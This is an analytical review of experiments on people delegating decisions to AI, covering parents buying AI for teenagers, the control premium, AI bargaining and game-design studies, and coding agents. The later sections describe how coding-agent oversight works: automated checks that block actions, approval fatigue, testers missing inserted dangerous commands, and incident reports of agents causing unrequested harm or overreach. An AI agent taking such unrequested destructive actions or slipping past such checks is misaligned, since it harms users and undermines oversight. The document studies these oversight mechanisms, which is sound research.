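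The warning lowered parents' estimate of AI's effect on test scores by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations (the working paper also gives 0.44). But it lowered the price they offered by only 36 cents, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83.

Competition alone wouldn't make parents ignore harm. A parent who thinks AI gives her child an advantage worth $30, and then learns that it does $10 worth of damage, may still want it, but she should offer less for it. In the working paper's formal model, bad news about AI can raise or lower demand, so the model doesn't strictly predict the result.

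In other experiments, warnings did reduce demand. In the second main experiment, where nobody read about short-term benefits, the warning lowered the average price parents offered by $4.22, from about $22.50. It also weakened the influence of other teenagers' use. In Bursztyn and colleagues' regression, the price rose by $2.09 for each ten-point increase in the percentage of other teenagers using AI without the warning, and by $1.41 with it. The warning therefore lowered the price by about $2 when 20 per cent of other teenagers used AI, and by about $6 when 80 per cent did. In a later experiment, a stronger warning also lowered the average price. It was based on a policy report which said that the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits. In both experiments, parents who had read the warning still offered more when more teenagers used AI, so the evidence that other people's use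 affects demand is more robust than the evidence that warnings fail.

### Social pressure or social learning

There are at least two reasons a parent might offer to pay more for AI when 80 per cent of teenagers use it. She may fear that her child will fall behind, which is social pressure. Or she may infer from so many families using AI that it works, which is social learning. If parents were only learning from one another, better information about AI would correct their mistakes, but a parent under social pressure could know exactly what AI does to her child and still buy it.

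The researchers reasoned that if parents took other families' use of AI as a sign of quality, they should be less keen on a ban when more teenagers used it. They asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20 or 80 per cent of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was two points higher at 80 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 674 parents learned from earlier survey responses that either about 40 or about 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI. Those who saw the higher figure rated Claude's quality 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale and were three points less likely to support a ban, but neither difference was statistically significant. Nor did these parents consider AI literacy significantly more important for their child's future.

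Bursztyn and colleagues overstate their case when they write that these tests rule out social learning as the driver of their results. Reading a figure of 80 rather than 40 per cent raised parents' estimates of teenage AI use by only 15 percentage points, a quarter of the range in the pricing scenarios. The data are compatible with an increase of up to half a point in perceived quality, and the increase could be larger over the full range. Unchanged support for a ban is also weaker evidence against social learning than it seems. If each new user makes things harder for everyone else, social pressure should have made a ban more popular as use spread, but there was no clear sign of that. Social learning probably isn't the main explanation, but it may account for part of the rise in price.

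Parents' own explanations help a little. In the American experiment, about 500 of the 993 parents preferred that no student use AI, but 458 of them let their own child use it at least rarely. The researchers asked those 458 why. The most common kind of answer, given by 20 per cent, was that other people use AI and their child has to keep up. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, because people often leave motives out of short written answers. But they also counted parents who said, for example, that AI is now so common that a teenager should know how to use it, and those parents may only have meant that it prepares their child for adult life. Another 13 per cent said their child used AI only outside schoolwork, and 11 per cent said they couldn't control it. Parents in either group can consistently support a ban without being caught in a race.

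### The preference for a ban

Among parents who had read only about the benefits, 44 per cent said they would prefer it if no student was allowed to use AI tools and students learned as they did before. Among those who had also read the warning, 57 per cent said so.

Like a firm in the bidding game, a parent can buy the product and still want a ban. Let $v(x, X)$ be how well off she is, where $x$ is 1 if her child uses AI and 0 if not, and $X$ is the share of other children who use it. If the subscription costs $p$, the working paper defines her as being in an "AI rat race" when

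$$v(1,X) - p \ge v(0,X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(0,0) \ge v(1,X) - p.$$

The first condition means that AI is worth its price to her, given what other children do. The second means that she would be at least as well off if nobody used it. Together they imply $v(0,0) \ge v(0,X)$, so in practice, as in that game, a parent is trapped only if other children's use harms children who don't use AI.

Three of the five researchers had already studied this kind of trap on social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, asking TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on giving up the platform for four weeks under different conditions.

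| Who gives up the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when the researchers have also offered other participants at the university money to quit | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These figures are averages across users, and individually 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to quit. The students weren't hostile to phone apps in general, since they put a positive value on navigation apps even when everyone would lose them. Only 5 per cent would prefer a world without navigation apps, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

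The social media study had an important advantage over the one on AI, because students' preferences about a collective shutdown could cost them money, whereas parents could support or reject an AI ban at no cost. The researchers promised to carry out a shutdown at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of students, and students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at about 45 per cent. But students who were unwilling to quit never gave a price, as only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in that stage.

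The social media study also shows how much answers can differ when money is at stake. Besides asking for prices, the researchers asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, though 60 per cent would have paid for a shutdown. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said yes and 46 per cent would have paid. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the two measures were highly correlated across individuals, so the yes-or-no question does measure something real. But the shares of parents who supported an AI ban could be much too high or much too low.

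Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that most parents are trapped. Without the warning, 56 per cent did not prefer a ban, and with it 43 per cent still did not. Opinion also depended on the kind of AI. In a further experiment, 202 parents considered Khanmigo, a tutor that guides students through problems, and Photomath, which solves them. Parents offered more for each tool when other teenagers used it, and the increases were similar. But 56 per cent wanted to ban tools that solve maths problems, while 39 per cent wanted to ban structured tutors.

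### From schoolwork to other decisions

Parents outside the experiments also encourage AI use that worries them. RAND's *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of about 1,000 American parents. Among those who believed AI undermines critical thinking, 53 per cent still encouraged their children to use it, according to Education Week's *Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?* (2026).

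Many parents may encourage their children to use AI because they like using it themselves, which is a simpler explanation than a race between families. EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead* reports that RAND compared four possible predictors of encouragement: income, parents' own AI use, their views on critical thinking, and whether they saw AI as cheating. Only parents' own use and their view on cheating predicted encouragement. The comparison did not include what other families did, so it can't show how much social pressure adds.

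It is also unclear whether AI would pass the performance test here. A parent may get better homework this term, but has reason to doubt that AI will help the child learn to reason without it. Stromberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese students for 30 months and found that using AI for homework reduced their closed-book exam scores by 20 per cent, according to PPC Land's report on their 2026 working paper. An AI tutor designed for learning may avoid this harm without doing much good. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year school experiment in which practising with Khanmigo produced gains similar to those from practising on the same platform without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days.

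A parent who buys a subscription has not delegated a decision in the strict sense, because her child might use it to get comments on a finished draft or to produce an essay to hand in. Nearly all the teenagers in the American experiment already used AI, mostly through free plans, so the prices measure demand for more of it rather than the decision to start. The parent makes the choice but the child bears most of any long-term harm, so an adult who stood to lose her own skills might respond more strongly to a warning.

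Nobody threatened these parents, so the pressure on them was competitive and not coercion in the narrow sense. Most could probably have refused while only slightly hurting their child's standing in class, and if so, their choice was still voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms and countries face the same dynamic when they rush to deploy AI. The experiments can't establish that, and the stakes may be very different. A firm that holds out could go bankrupt, which would put it under more pressure than the parents. But a firm can tell from its accounts within months whether AI is paying off, while parents may wait years to learn how it affected their child's reasoning.

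## Experiments in which people keep control although AI does better

The parents in those experiments were partly responding to other families. If the argument from superior performance is right, people should also hand decisions to AI when nobody else's choices affect them. Researchers can test this by giving people a capable AI system, paying them for good results and leaving them free to ignore it. In the experiments so far, many people have ignored the AI or preferred a version that let them make the final decision.

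### What people pay to rely on themselves

Economists have measured the control premium in experiments where people chose between relying on themselves and relying on another person. In *The Control Premium* (2014), whose procedure is set out in a 2012 working paper of the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler asked people to bet on quiz answers. Each participant looked briefly at ten questions from her own quiz and ten from a partner's, and estimated the chance that she would answer each of hers correctly and that he would answer each of his correctly. The researchers rewarded accurate estimates. She then made ten choices, each between a bet that paid $20 if she got a particular question right and a bet that paid $20 if her partner got a particular question of his right. For each choice, the screen showed her two estimates but not the questions.

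Suppose she gives herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55 per cent. Betting on herself is worth $10 on average and betting on him is worth $11, so if she bets on herself, she gives up $1 on average to keep control of the result. Overconfidence can't explain this choice, because the estimates are her own.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of choices. If they had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to do so in 56.4 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to retain control. The working paper found a smaller gap, 59.9 against 56.3 per cent. It also showed that people mostly kept control when doing so cost them little in expected earnings. When the two estimates were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves 12 points more often than money alone would explain. When the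 estimates were more than 20 points apart, almost everyone chose the better bet.

A minority of participants accounted for much of the premium. Of the 69 whose choices fitted a consistent price for control, 45 showed no clear premium under the working paper's stricter rule, 18 would pay for control, and six would pay to avoid it.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide for its own sake, beyond its value as a means to a better result. In a follow-up in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira considered whether the reason was a desire for independence from others, for power or for self-reliance, and found that only self-reliance mattered significantly. This suggests that people would still value the right to decide for its own sake if a machine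 took the partner's place, because someone who wants to rely on herself would object to depending on software as much as on another person, while someone who only dislikes depending on other people may not.

### One AI as adviser, coach and delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI system that bargains somewhat better than people. In the experiment, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours. On each turn, one player has 60 seconds to offer chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players keep whatever value they have gained.

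Suppose red chips are worth 80 cents to the player whose turn it is and 20 cents to one of the others. If she gives him five green chips for five red ones, each gains $1.50, and if they swap six for six, each gains $1.80. Small trades therefore waste part of the possible gain, but she doesn't know what red chips are worth to him and may be afraid to ask for too many.

Every group played one game in each of three modes, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On each turn, a player could use the AI or play by hand, and the others couldn't see which she chose. Only the delegate mode is delegation in the strict sense, because there the player couldn't change or veto the AI's move.

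| Mode | What the AI does | Players who would choose it for another game | Offers made with the AI | Group's gains compared with human-only groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggests a move, which the player can change | 44.0% | 54.9% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Comments on a move the player has drafted | 15.2% | 43.4% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Makes the move itself | 19.3% | 48.5% | +8.4 points |

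The remaining 21.4 per cent wanted no AI. The last column is in percentage points of the largest gain the group could have made. In an earlier study, human-only groups achieved 53.7 per cent of that gain.

Players preferred the adviser by more than two to one, although only the delegate seemed to help them much. But they were much less reluctant to use the delegate than their stated preferences suggest. They let it make almost half their offers, and used the adviser for 55 per cent. The question about another game was hypothetical, whereas their choices on each turn affected their pay.

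The evidence that the delegate helped is also weaker than it looks in the table. If the delegate had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. After Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three such comparisons, the figure rose to 10 in 100, which is not significant by the usual standard. The human-only groups came from a different study, so the two sets of players may have differed. In simulations where AI agents played all three seats, they achieved only 59.5 per cent of the possible gain. Groups that used the delegate for half their offers apparently reached about 62 per cent, which suggests that they may have been lucky.

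### How players diluted the AI's offers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the modes to a "human filter". When players asked the adviser for an offer, 29 per cent changed it. Nearly half of those changes made the trade smaller, and 37 per cent made it larger. Coached players mostly kept to their own plans. Only 30.5 per cent altered an offer after hearing the AI's comments, and when responding to someone else's offer, they stuck with their first decision 96 per cent of the time. Time pressure may explain some of this, because the AI took more than ten seconds to answer, which left players in these two modes less time to think.

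Players did weaken the AI's offers by editing them, but in the researchers' data this seems to explain little of the delegate's advantage over the adviser. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help earned the two traders $3.20 between them, almost as much as the delegate's $3.29. Offers that players made by hand differed much more, earning $3.11 in delegate games and $2.68 in adviser games. If handmade offers had earned no more in delegate games than in adviser games, the average trade in delegate games would have earned about $2.96 instead of $3.20, nearly the same as the $2.94 in adviser games.

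Zhu and colleagues consider two possible explanations for why handmade offers were better when a delegate was available. Players may have learned from the delegate's bolder offers, or skilled bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the only AI available would have made the whole move for them.

Players who never let the delegate make an offer each gained, on average, 21.8 per cent of what the group could have made, compared with 20.1 per cent for those who did use the delegate and 17.9 per cent for players in human-only groups. The gain over human-only groups was on the edge of significance before correction and not significant after it, but there is no sign that players lost by refusing to delegate. They may even have benefited from other people's use of the AI, whereas in the bidding game between haulage firms, a firm that delegated made its rival poorer.

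### Game designers who expected to beat the AI

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied creative work, where people might expect to keep an advantage over AI for longer. Their three studies had 1,025 participants. In the first, 296 amateurs designed simple computer games with a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each began with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and gave the agent three rounds of instructions to improve it, playing the current version between rounds. In the second, 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals did the same.

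For the AI's games, another Anthropic model was given the same kind of basic game and asked to make it more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one paragraph of ideas, which the same coding agent built. The model could not test or improve the result. Because the human designers also left the programming to AI, the experiment compared people with AI only at deciding what the game should be like.

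Other participants then stated the most they would pay to play the new game instead of the basic one for at least a minute. The pricing rule was of the same kind as in the experiments with parents. In the first study, they offered $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateurs'. A separate group of 549 buyers also valued the AI's games more highly than the professionals', but by a smaller margin. They rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished.

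Before seeing any of the AI's work, amateur designers predicted that its game would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. After reading the AI's paragraph of ideas, but before the coding agent had built the game, both groups predicted that the AI's game would fetch more.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked designers what they would pay to design a game rather than skip the task. More than nine in ten answers were above zero, with an average of $0.41 for amateurs and $0.46 for professionals. These amounts could include a control premium, but skipping the task also meant losing the money a buyer would have paid for the game. After finishing their games, amateurs expected to receive $0.52 on average and professionals $0.55, so they may have been paying only for a chance to earn more. The designers clearly enjoyed the work, and most would pay for a link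 to their finished game. But the researchers did not measure the premium directly, which would have required letting designers choose to have the AI design the game and still keep the proceeds.

Buyers did not share the designers' attachment to human work. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed a game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That drop could easily be due to chance. No designer lost a sale to the AI in the experiment, because each buyer chose between a new game and a basic one. In an ordinary market, designers could lose sales to the AI, and that would put competitive pressure on a free choice to keep control.

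### A lasting preference or a mistaken belief

There are two ways to read these results. People may want to decide for themselves even when they know it costs them something, in which case better information won't change their minds. Or they may not realise how good the AI is, and will delegate once they find out. Let $\hat g$ be how much better a person thinks the AI would do, and let $c$ be her control premium. She keeps the decision if

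$$\hat g < c.$$

Suppose a participant puts a $10 premium on control, so she delegates only if she expects the AI to earn her more than $10 extra. If the AI would earn her an extra $12 but she believes it would earn her only $3, she keeps the decision, though she would delegate if she knew the true figure. If the AI would earn her only $8 extra, she would keep the decision even if she knew that.

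The game designers' predictions support the second reading, since one paragraph was enough to correct their belief about who would do better. In the bargaining experiment, the AI did somewhat better on the performance test, but players had no evidence of this when they decided whether to delegate, because the instructions deliberately didn't mention how well it played. Players who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. Those who wanted no AI were less confident of playing well than the others, so thinking they were unusually good at the game wasn't their reason for refusing.

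People may be slow to correct such beliefs when they have to learn from results. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar, travel plans and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Participants could accept its output or do the task themselves, and their choice depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. They revised these beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If a run of correct answers should have raised someone's estimate from 60 to 70 per cent, it typically rose to about 65. Participants also carried over their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who first uses AI for a task it does badly may therefore continue to underrate it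 on other tasks.

The quiz bets are the best evidence for a lasting preference, because Owens and colleagues knew what participants believed and still saw them pay for control. Some of the bargainers also gave reasons that fit such a preference. One preferred the adviser because "I still have full control". But another, who wanted no AI, wrote "I don't trust AI bots", which could express either a preference or a belief.

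Both readings are probably partly right, but a premium of the size found in the quiz would only delay delegation. In the games market, a designer who kept control gave up 10 of the 47 cents that the AI's game would have earned, or about 21 per cent. A designer who knew the true prices and would sacrifice no more than 15 per cent would let the AI design the game. As AI improves, people will give up more by keeping control, and fewer will think it worthwhile. The second premise of AI Impacts' argument, that most decisions will go to AI where competence matters, could then hold even if people care about control. It would fail if the premium grew along with that loss, as it might for decisions people see as central to their lives.

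None of these experiments involved decisions of that kind. A quiz bet paid at most $20, the bargainers earned an average bonus of $4.50 in about an hour, and nobody could offer more than a dollar for a game. With higher stakes, people would lose more by ignoring a better system, but they would also have more reason to fear its mistakes, especially at work, where they might have to answer for them. The sessions were also too short to show whether a preference for control lasts. Over the three rounds of a bargaining game, players' use of AI to make offers stayed about the same, while their use of it to respond to offers fell.

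### What people say they want to hand over

Surveys can cover more important decisions, but only hypothetically. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine everyday tasks from a list of 45 and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of answers, none of it in 16 per cent, and part of it in the rest.

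The answers varied with the kind of task. People wanted to hand over the whole task in 25 per cent of answers about communication and 21 per cent of those about travel, but in only 10 per cent of those about mental health and emotional support. In 32 per cent of answers about mental health and emotional support, they wanted no AI involvement. Wheeler and colleagues also summarise a study by Shao and others of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

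Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work but a person keeps some oversight or the final decision. One respondent wanted an AI to arrange appointments but to ask before confirming any. But when respondents described in their own words how the AI should do a task, they asked it to act or produce the result itself in 48 per cent of answers, and explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 9 per cent. Some may have taken that right for granted, but if the others meant what they wrote, people may be more willing to delegate in the strict sense than the paper's conclusion implies.

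Trust in the AI was closely associated with how much people wanted to delegate to it. Each extra point of trust, rated from 1 to 5, went with 0.47 points more delegation on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling went with only 0.08 points less. This fits the idea that beliefs about AI matter more than a wish to do things oneself, although people may also say they distrust a system because they don't want to use it.

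The respondents were unusually friendly to AI, with 62 per cent describing their attitude as positive or very positive, so the general public may want to delegate less. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do somewhat more of that task. Using AI may have made them more willing to delegate, or they may have tried it because they already liked the idea. Researchers can't tell which from a single survey, but they can follow the same people over time, as they have with programmers whose trust in coding agents changes with experience.

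## Programmers who let coding agents act without approval

Programmers have handed a lot of work to AI, and their software records how closely they supervise it. A coding agent is an AI system that can read and change a software project's files and run commands on a computer. If a programmer asks one to find out why a web page loads slowly, it might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, with no new instruction for each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each led to about ten actions. Based on an AI model's reading of the transcripts, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, such as which files to change.

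A single command can delete a folder or publish private code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode therefore shows an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses the action, before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Other modes skip the prompt for file edits or for almost everything. A user who approves each command keeps formal authority over it, whether or not she reads it. If she turns the prompts off, she delegates those commands in the strict sense, although she can still stop the agent midway and check the finished code before anyone uses it.

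### Experience and trust

Experienced users turn off approval prompts more often than new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Manual approval was the default at the time, so anyone using automatic approval had chosen to delegate.

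But some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who kept using the agent, so the increase doesn't show that each user came to trust it twice as much. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached that many.

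Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic counted everything the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop as one turn. It interprets the increase as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who are asked to approve every command have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a command before it runs. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The higher rate shows that some of them are still watching, though perhaps less closely than before.

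The longest unattended runs grew too. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January the figure was over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest runs grew smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. If better models were the only reason people delegated more, those runs should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more independence than users gave them, and suggests that heavy users were gradually building trust.

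The smooth growth is decent evidence that capability was not the only cause, but it is weaker evidence about the role of trust, because users were also trying more ambitious tasks and Anthropic kept improving the program around the model. Anthropic's chart also shows a seven-day average, which would blur a sudden jump, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Still, the argument from superior performance needs a small correction, because people did not hand over the work as soon as the AI could do it. Many needed weeks or months of use first. This fits with what Biswas and colleagues found, that people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only about half as far as they should.

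### From manual approval to an automated check

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that new sessions on its individual and small-team plans would no longer start with manual approval. The change took effect a week later, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) for the technology site 9to5Mac. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

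On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same kinds of plan the following week. At first, large companies had to opt in. In current versions of Claude Code, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan.

Users can return to manual mode with a keystroke, and anyone who had already set a different default keeps it. But a new user who never looks at the setting now delegates automatically, whereas in July she would have had to opt in. The share of sessions that run without manual approval is therefore now a poor measure of what people want. The share of users who switch back to manual mode would be a better measure.

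The change also had opposite effects on different users. Moving to auto mode adds some supervision for someone who had switched off all checks, but someone who had been reading every command no longer decides on most of them. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about a kind of command.

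### How well people review commands

Anthropic justified the change partly by how people had used manual approval. Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts for individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported that users approved 93 per cent of prompts, and had used the term "approval fatigue" to describe people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

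A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 97 per cent of commands are harmless and useful, a careful reader will approve 97 per cent. A user may also reject a harmless plan because it isn't what she had in mind. Plans and commands also give her different amounts of information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, observes that plans and previews of edits give users the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A programmer who can tell whether she wants customer addresses moved to a new table may not be able to tell what a long command will do to the old one.

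To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 per cent).

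| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. A person who clicked through prompts as these testers did would therefore have added almost nothing to the check. Both let 110 commands through.

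Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. Early in a session, before they had much chance to get tired, they refused only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 per cent. Many may not have understood the command, or may not have cared because they were working in a test environment and none of their own files were at risk. Programmers on their own projects would probably do better, but they would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the check.

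The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. Anthropic reports that about a tenth of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action, but it doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model graded the harm.

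All these figures come from the seller, which gains if customers let its agents run longer. Independent researchers have found some of the same problems with human approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval goes well or that an automated check is reliable, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions an outside benchmark in which such checks missed some cases.

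### What programmers gain in speed

Programmers use agents mainly to get more done, but their own impressions of whether they do have been unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none.

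The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

These developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or to later models. The trial is more useful as evidence about developers' beliefs, because even after many hours with the tools, they did not realise that AI was slowing them down. A programmer can't easily notice a slowdown, because she does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

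METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but it did not work as planned. Developers were increasingly unwilling to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). One compared doing too much without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

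| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. That is likely, but it assumes developers' expectations had become more accurate since the first trial, when they were wrong about whether AI would save time. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

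No employer or rival was pressing these developers to use AI for the study. METR offered them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and some declined rather than give up AI for half of the tasks. The earlier study had paid $150 an hour, so the lower rate probably contributed. Even so, the refusals seem to reflect a real preference for working with AI, which need not depend on speed. Some developers in the first trial had found working with AI easier. If a programmer's goal is an easier day, AI can pass the performance test by her own standards even if it makes her slower.

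Surveys suggest a strong preference too, though they are weaker evidence. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. The median respondent also said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but the question was hypothetical and an AI model estimated the salaries. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains. It could examine the work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

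The best evidence on whole companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 firms to compare how output changed as firms adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the extra code only partly turned into extra software because colleagues had to review it. According to *Study*, a UA.News summary of the research, lines of code rose by 30 per cent and proposed changes by 23 per cent. The average time from proposing a change to including it in the product rose by 49 per cent, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. The rate at which firms completed planned tasks and features did not change by a statistically significant amount.

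So the slowdown of early 2025 is probably out of date, and agents now seem to speed up the writing of code. The gain in finished software is much less certain. The firms' records end in March 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models have continued to improve rapidly since then. The review figures also show that programmers who let an agent run commands freely have not necessarily given up control of the product. In many firms, people still decide which changes go in, and they spend more of their time on this than before.

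### Choice, fatigue, defaults and mistaken belief

Whether coding agents pass the performance test depends on which decision the programmer gives up. In Anthropic's test, the automated check was far better than people at judging whether a command was safe to run. Anthropic had this evidence before it changed the default, but most users started delegating without it. Those who turned the prompts off in 2025 had no automated check, only their own experience of the agent, and the first METR trial shows how misleading that experience can be.

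Some programmers who let agents act without approval may have made a sensible choice. Suppose an agent shows a programmer 200 prompts a day, and reading each one properly takes her 20 seconds, or 67 minutes in total. If one command in 10,000 would destroy a day's work, and she would notice four out of five of those, reading the prompts saves her less than eight minutes a day on average. She is better off not reading them, even if she judges commands better than any machine. If the same command would destroy a month's work, reading would save her about two and a half hours a day on average and would be well worth the effort.

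*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Informed programmers would instead read more carefully when more is at stake. Most respondents were very worried about leaked data and unsafe commands, but those who were more aware of the risks were not more careful about approving actions. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review.

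The results fit fatigue better than a calculated choice, although these developers may have relied on later tests to catch mistakes and were describing their habits from memory. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving, and that companies should not take it as a wish to hand over the decision. This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments, because users who click "allow" 97 times out of 100 may want no prompts, but they may equally want fewer and clearer ones.

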